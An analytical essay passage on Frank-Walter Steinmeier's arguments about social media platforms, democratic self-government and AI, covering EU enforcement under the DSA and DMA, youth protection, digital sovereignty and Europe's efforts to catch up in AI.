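The reversals showed as clearly as the suspensions had that a leading politician's access to the public depended on who ran the company and what suited it. Elon Musk restored Trump's Twitter account in November 2022 after polling users. Musk chose the question and the date, and nothing obliged him to accept the result, so the poll did not make the decision democratic. Meta restored Trump's accounts in early 2023, and two years later it agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

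If the companies had done nothing, they would still have been making a decision, because they would have gone on carrying and ranking Trump's posts. The practical remedy is to set rules for how they moderate. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook may ban posts that break no criminal law, but that before suspending users it must tell them, give the reason and let them respond. The EU's Digital Services Act added a right to complain to the platform and to take the dispute to an independent body.

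Such procedures would have made Trump's suspension less arbitrary, but Twitter would still have written the rule it applied. The objection is therefore strong against merely appealing to companies to act responsibly, and weaker against laws on how they must treat users. The Künast case shows a way to rely on companies even less, by having a court decide whether a post is unlawful and holding the person who wrote it responsible.

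### What regulators have done

In 2025 and 2026 the European Commission imposed these fines under the two laws:

- April 2025, DMA: €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026).
- 5 December 2025, DSA: €120 million on X, the first such decision under that law, according to the Japanese-language website Remember Who Did What.
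- First half of 2026, DSA: €200 million on the online marketplace Temu. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) covers the fine and the plan that Temu submitted afterwards.
- 20 July 2026, DSA: €550 million on the marketplace AliExpress for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, a record under that law at the time, as reported by Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*.
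- 23 July 2026, DMA: €890 million on Google, of which €460 million was for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers, according to Xinhua.

None of these fines punished a company for leaving a lawful opinion online. X was fined for letting anyone buy a "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check, keeping an inadequate archive of its advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers need such data to test claims like Steinmeier's. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to correct these violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

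American objections go beyond free speech. The fine on Google was about competition, yet The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) described it as defying American criticism and threats of retaliatory tariffs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, can easily bear a fine of this size, since it takes in roughly €890 million a day. The order to end both practices within 60 days or face daily penalties probably matters more to the company than the fine.

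Steinmeier complained mainly about feeds that hold people's attention at democracy's expense, and no fine on this list deals with that. Some unfinished cases come closer, including preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which Sarah K describes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). She writes for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group with a stake in the dispute, since its chief executive was among the five people the State Department targeted. On 6 November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

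On 3 December the Commission announced another preliminary finding, this time against Meta over fraudulent advertisements displayed billions of times in the EU. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company can now examine the file and reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission had opened the proceedings in April 2024. Steinmeier asked in 2025 what everyone was waiting for, and by that standard the process is slow, but the companies' right to defend themselves is part of the rule of law he appeals to.

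Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* reported in November 2026 that Germany's states plan to intervene in feeds more directly, by having services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube regularly show users journalistic content of public value in their personal feeds. This would partly fill the role of the editors whose absence Steinmeier regretted in 2021. Someone would have to decide which journalism qualifies, however, and that would raise the free-speech objection again in a new form.

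### Protecting minors

Under the DSA, platforms that minors can use must already give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's guidelines recommend the most protective settings by default for children's accounts, and according to Sarah K, the Commission increasingly uses these guidelines as a benchmark in its cases. In 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram, and called the company's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". It also criticised four pornography sites for relying on visitors to state their own age.

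A general age limit for social media is a separate and more contested step. The German government set up an expert commission on protecting children online in September 2025, and in November Steinmeier urged everyone not to let the debate drag on. Later that month the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16, with parents able to consent from 13. In August 2026, after an American trial against Meta, consumer advocates were still calling for stricter rules in Germany, according to *Verbraucherschützer wollen strengere Social-Media-Regulierung* (2026). The protections under discussion included time limits, night-time locks and switched-off notifications.

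An age limit could add to Steinmeier's concerns, because a platform has to check everyone's age to keep children out, and companies will learn more about their users unless the checking system is well designed. An age limit would also do little about the danger to democracy he described in 2021, since most of the people who believed and spread the stolen-election story were adults. Limits on autoplay or infinite scroll could change the feeds of voters as well as children.

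## Self-government, European sovereignty and AI

Rules for platforms are of little use to Europe unless it can enforce them against companies based elsewhere. German politicians usually call this a problem of "digital sovereignty", a phrase with three meanings. It can mean that citizens control their own data and form their own judgments, which is close to what Steinmeier calls Mündigkeit. It can mean that a democracy can make and enforce laws for technology. And it can mean that Europe does not depend on foreign technology. These do not always go together. Signal, an encrypted American messenger, gives its users a lot of control over their data but does not make Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

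Steinmeier seldom uses the word "sovereignty". In March 2021, he asked whether "Datensouveränität" (data sovereignty) required limits on collecting personal data or a right to have particular data deleted, so he meant citizens' control over their data. In July 2024, he spoke of Mündigkeit and dependence but not of sovereignty. In *Rede bei der Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz* (2025), the German text of his speech at the Munich Security Conference, he called for "digitale Unabhängigkeit" (digital independence). The government uses the term more freely. The research ministry's *Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (BMFTR, 2026) lists sovereignty as a goal alongside competitiveness.

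### The hope for joint rules with America

In 2021 Steinmeier wanted Europe and the United States to write the rules together, rather than for Europe to become independent of the United States. Joe Biden had been president for less than six weeks and was planning a summit for democracy, and Margrethe Vestager had just offered Washington a joint approach. Steinmeier saw a "historic chance" for America and Europe to find free and democratic answers, and said that others would not even look for them. He said Russia and China had made complete control of the internet a defining element of authoritarian rule. He hoped an agreement between Europe and America would be a first step towards a free "technosphere", a kind of global accord on the future of democracy.

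This was sovereignty in the sense of making law, but allied democracies would make it together rather than Europe alone. Steinmeier admitted that Europe and the United States differed on free speech, data protection and the regulation of business, but he thought their debates were converging. The convergence did not last. The EU and the United States founded a Trade and Technology Council that June, but it could not legislate, and Congress never passed a counterpart to the Digital Services Act. By the end of 2025, the American government was barring a former EU commissioner from the country over that law. Steinmeier's plan depended on who governed in Washington, and he offered no alternative in case that changed.

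In Munich in February 2025, Steinmeier listed Russia's digital campaigns, China's use of technology for autocratic power and the new concentration of power in the United States as reasons for concern. He said that democracy needed a strong Europe to assert itself, and that this required massive investment in technology. He fully supported that week's announcements from Brussels and Paris about investing in European AI, and insisted that the race was still undecided. He also demanded that TikTok, X and other companies obey European law.

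The announcements from Paris show how easily people confuse investment with independence. President Emmanuel Macron had presented plans for €109 billion of AI investment in France, but much of it was to come from foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian firm Brookfield. Although French law applies to any data centre in France, a foreign owner can still decide whom it serves and when to sell it.

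### Decisions that nobody elected

Steinmeier had applied his thinking about self-government to AI well before Munich. In a June 2023 speech to an order of distinguished scholars and artists, *Rede vor den Mitgliedern des Ordens Pour le mérite*, Steinmeier (2023) asked whether AI should make political decisions for a government, since it supposedly knows more and decides faster. He answered that neither AI nor the companies running it are democratically elected. An algorithm might offer good or even just decisions, but it could not take responsibility for them or make them legitimate. He added that data from the past are not enough to decide about the future, because democracy means negotiating and changing things.

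He also called AI mediocre, "at least so far", a judgment that has dated quickly. His main argument still holds, because giving better advice does not give an AI system any more of a mandate. A harder case is an elected minister who signs whatever the system recommends because nobody in the ministry can check it. Steinmeier partly anticipated this by demanding that people be able to verify any decision in which AI plays a part.

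### The July 2024 speech

Steinmeier discussed the subject most fully in his July 2024 speech at Forum Bellevue, in which he asked whether the digital public sphere needs a new Enlightenment. He organised the speech around understanding, responsibility and trust.

On the need to understand technology, Steinmeier recalled that Gutenberg had only wanted to sell printed matter in bulk, yet his press made the Reformation and, later, democracy possible. Since people can rarely undo an invention, they need to understand what it may do to society. It was the 300th anniversary of Kant's birth, and Steinmeier took Kant's idea of Mündigkeit as his standard. He said it runs counter to the idea of the Enlightenment when citizens become suppliers of data and depend on technologies, business models and content they do not properly understand. He wanted better media education and better protection against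 abuse.

This asks a lot of citizens, who do not understand how most of the technology they use works. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff takes a more practical view in heise online's *Philosopher*. He argues that not everyone in a complex society can understand how a system works inside, so independent people and institutions must be able to check it. Such checks would connect citizens' control to law, because companies seldom open their systems to outsiders unless forced to.

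Steinmeier asked who decides what the future looks like: tech giants, start-ups, markets, authoritarian regimes or democratic societies. He called for common European answers that would leave citizens free to decide and able to act politically. He quoted Mustafa Suleyman, whom he introduced as a British entrepreneur and AI expert, on how the future both depends on these technologies and is endangered by them. Suleyman had been running the consumer AI business of Microsoft, itself a tech giant, since that March.

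Steinmeier praised the AI Act as extensive and as proof that Europe had taken responsibility very quickly. He said that if Europe succeeded, it could set standards worldwide, and "made in Europe" could become a seal of quality for a path between pure "data capitalism" and autocratic surveillance. The praise for speed was generous, since more than three years passed between the Commission's proposal and the act's entry into force. ChatGPT appeared during that time, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. A seal of quality is also only useful if Europe has products to sell, and Steinmeier conceded that Germany was better at AI research than at bringing the results to market.

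On trust, he addressed disinformation and called for something like a seal of origin for information. A camera or publisher can attach to a file a cryptographically signed record of its origin and edits. Such a seal shows who vouches for a picture, but a newspaper can sign a false story, and an honest witness with an old phone may have no seal. It therefore helps most when readers already have reason to trust the sender.

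He then mentioned proposals for an alternative to the global platforms, such as a joint European media platform organised like a public broadcaster. It would make Europe less dependent on "American or Chinese algorithms". This was the only part of the speech on technological independence. He remarked that the idea was more than ten years old and left his guests to judge whether it was realistic. Its age is a bad sign. Public broadcasters can supply good programmes, but people stay on Instagram because their friends and relatives are there, and broadcasters cannot make them move. The platform would also need a ranking algorithm, and somebody would have to set its criteria. Germany at least has experience with supervisory councils in which churches, unions and other groups oversee broadcasters, which is a somewhat better starting point than a ministry.

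### AI as a tool

Two years later, in Lindau, Steinmeier said that people probably could not yet imagine how fast and radically AI would change their lives. He warned that a single deepfake, an AI-made forgery of a real person, can destroy that person's reputation, often beyond repair, and that women and girls suffer most. He also saw ways AI could help democracy, such as countering disinformation and making public data easier for citizens to follow. He considered it most important that humans keep control and that AI remain a tool that supports human judgment and autonomy without replacing them.

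Steinmeier returns here to Mündigkeit, now with a machine as the possible guardian. But he did not mention any company in the passage, and "humans" could mean citizens, engineers or a chief executive, so a system controlled by one executive would still be under human control. Mühlhoff objects to the word "tool". According to heise online, he calls AI an instrument of power because technology influences the purposes for which people use it, and he sees little orientation towards the common good as long as practically only corporations with a lot of capital can produce and use large models. His objection shows that keeping AI a tool requires a decision about who controls it, though it does not refute Steinmeier, who was describing what AI should be.

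A few days before Lindau, according to osna.fm's *German President Warns Against Political Misuse of AI*, Steinmeier's office responded to reports that Thuringia's minister-president, Mario Voigt, and the federal digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had used AI to draft speeches and articles. The office said that any political text "must always be attributable to a human being" and should express human reflection and critical judgment. Steinmeier did not use AI to write his speeches, and his staff used it only for research. *Steinmeier warnt vor KI-Missbrauch in der Politik* (2026) credited the news magazine *Der Spiegel* with the story.

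The same statement confirmed that staff prepare drafts for the president, as they do for most heads of state. So listeners could never assume that a politician wrote every sentence. The rule makes more sense as one about responsibility, requiring politicians to have thought the text through and be ready to defend it. A politician could meet or fail that standard with a draft from either an AI or a speechwriter. One reason to still prefer human drafts is that a speechwriter can object. If many politicians drafted with the same two or three models, the makers of those models would gain an influence over political language that no speechwriter has had.

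### From feeds to AI companies

Steinmeier's 2021 argument needs additions to cover AI companies. He directed it at services funded by advertising, which he distinguished from Apple and Microsoft. Most AI developers sell subscriptions and access to their models, so by that reasoning they would have little interest in making people angry. That distinction has blurred since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI and rents out the computing power that AI requires, so concerns about power in AI apply to it whatever its business model.

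Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal and one of Steinmeier's two guests in July 2024, has long argued that the AI boom grew out of the platforms' data business. Many of the techniques were old, and they became powerful when companies applied them using the enormous amounts of data and computing power they had built up, largely for advertising. If she is right, advertising matters to AI mainly because it paid for this head start. Few others have such resources, so start-ups and universities must rent them or make deals with the big companies, and AI products then gather still more data about people.

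Steinmeier introduced her as an informed critic of AI who had opposed surveillance while still at Google, but he did not make this argument himself or say anything in his speech that commits him to it. According to his office, the Bundespräsidialamt (2024), the discussion focused on how AI and social media affect political debate and public opinion.

The figures mostly support Whittaker:

- **Computing power:** The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%.
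- **Capital:** Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in February 2026 that it planned to invest $175 billion to $185 billion that year, largely in servers and data centres.
- **Data:** Germany's development ministry put the share of AI models that rely on commercial providers' proprietary data sets at more than 90%, in an article for the Global Solutions Initiative. This is the weakest figure, because it depends on which models one counts, and large language models also learn from web pages that anyone can read.
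- **Suppliers:** Nvidia designs most of the chips for training AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones.

The best objection is that AI developers compete much harder than social networks do. A user who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another without losing touch with friends. Some developers, including Chinese ones and France's Mistral, also let anyone download their models. A German hospital that runs such a model on its own servers sends no patient data abroad and need not fear that somebody will switch the model off. This weakens the case for treating chatbots like Facebook. The objection applies less to chips and data centres, because anyone who wants to train the next model still needs them and their supply is more concentrated than the services that citizens see.

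A chatbot also has a different kind of power from a feed, because it writes the answer itself, usually without showing what it left out, while a feed selects from what other people wrote. Steinmeier touched on this in 2023 when he asked where it would lead if AI gave very plausible explanations that had little to do with reality. Such answers could weaken citizens' judgment even if no company sold advertising and there were twenty equally large suppliers.

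### "Europe cannot say no"

On 1 November 2026, the day before the government's digital summit in Berlin, the news agency dpa-AFX reported Steinmeier's view that Europe must catch up with the United States and China in AI to have a say in its regulation. dpa-AFX's *Steinmeier* (2026) carried the headline that Europe cannot say no to AI. In *Steinmeier nennt KI Technologiefrage des 21. Jahrhunderts* (2026), Steinmeier called AI "the technology question of the 21st century" and warned of its possible consequences for democratic societies.

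In July 2024 Steinmeier expected good European rules to set standards for the world. He now argued that Europe had to build technology first to have a say in the rules.

The AI Act is the obvious counterexample. Europe passed it while far behind in AI, and it binds any company that offers AI in the EU, because the EU can set conditions for access to its market. But this only works as long as Europe can do without the products it excludes. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU and Apple delayed AI features there, both citing European regulation. Europeans could manage without those. If hospitals, factories and ministries come to depend on a handful of American models, a threat to withdraw them will put more pressure on the EU in a dispute over the law.

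Europe cannot easily use market access to influence some of the rules that govern AI. According to the cybersecurity research centre ATHENE (2025), whoever controls the large base models and their initial training determines the rules of the digital world, and American firms lead, with Chinese firms some way behind. These rules are design decisions, such as what a model learns from and which requests it refuses. A regulator can test the finished model and demand changes, but only after the developer has made most of the choices. Steinmeier's claim is therefore too strong when applied to European law, but fairly convincing for design decisions and for any worldwide agreement on AI, where governments with leading developers at home have more to offer or withhold.

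As for saying no, Europe can refuse particular uses, and the AI Act already bans several. Steinmeier's own office had refused one in June.

### What catching up is for

The German government also wants to catch up, but for different reasons. Ahead of the summit it saw strong pressure to act and wanted Germany to become an "AI nation" (Rhein-Zeitung's *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»*, 2026). At the end of November Wildberger still thought Europe could close the gap (Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich*, 2026). Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, had complained in September that Europe concentrates too much on regulation and is falling behind the leaders (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär*). Jarzombek sees regulation as a distraction from catching up, whereas Steinmeier wants Europe to catch up so that it has a say in regulation.

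Politicians also disagree about how fast AI should develop. When leading American AI companies proposed slowing development in September, the German government was sceptical, according to *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026). *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) describes European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as more receptive and opposed to Trump on the issue. Chancellor Friedrich Merz took a softer line on the day of the summit. He wanted AI to follow human values and saw no reason to put speed above everything else, according to the freenet article *Merz* (2026). A slowdown by the leading companies would help Europe catch up, provided Europe did not have to slow down too.

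The summit concentrated on Germany's lag in AI. The same day, in Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Experte warnt vor Risiken von KI für Demokratie* (2026), the communication scholar Christoph Neuberger of the Free University of Berlin warned of AI's risks to democracy. Faster AI development in Germany would not remove those risks. A European chatbot can mislead voters just as an American one can, and if it is funded by advertising, the company behind it will have the same incentive to hold their attention.

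European ownership does not ensure that a company will defer to European democracy either. According to *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* in the Marxist daily junge Welt, Siemens head Roland Busch told Bloomberg that his company would direct most of a planned €1 billion AI investment to the United States and China unless the AI Act changed. Businesses often give legislators such warnings, and Busch may have been right about the act's costs. But he was using a Munich-based company's investment as leverage over a law that elected politicians had passed.

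Europe could also try to become indispensable in a few fields instead of catching up in every one. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2025) recommended this in a memo, citing as its model the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers everywhere need to make the most advanced chips. It suggested industrial AI for precision manufacturing, energy-saving chips and highly secure systems for critical infrastructure. This is cheaper than competing with Alphabet and fits what German industry is good at. Still, the United States got the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports to China, so even this monopoly has not protected the Netherlands from American pressure.

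Germany is also trying the expensive approach. Its Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) has committed to raise and spend €3 billion on three European frontier labs, according to the agency's *#117 Mirko Holzer und Johannes Otterbach* (2025). Alphabet plans to invest roughly fifty times as much in 2026 alone, so the labs will have to find a cheaper method or much more money. If they have to raise that money from American cloud companies, Europe's spending will have created a new dependence on those companies.

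Supporting three labs at least avoids relying on a single one. The state could also attach conditions, for example that the labs publish their models, let independent researchers test them and give universities access to their computers. Each condition would serve citizens or legislators directly, even if no lab ever caught up with Alphabet. Without such conditions, a government that has put billions into a lab has a strong reason to treat it leniently, and the two would grow as close as the businesspeople and politicians Steinmeier warned about in Munich.
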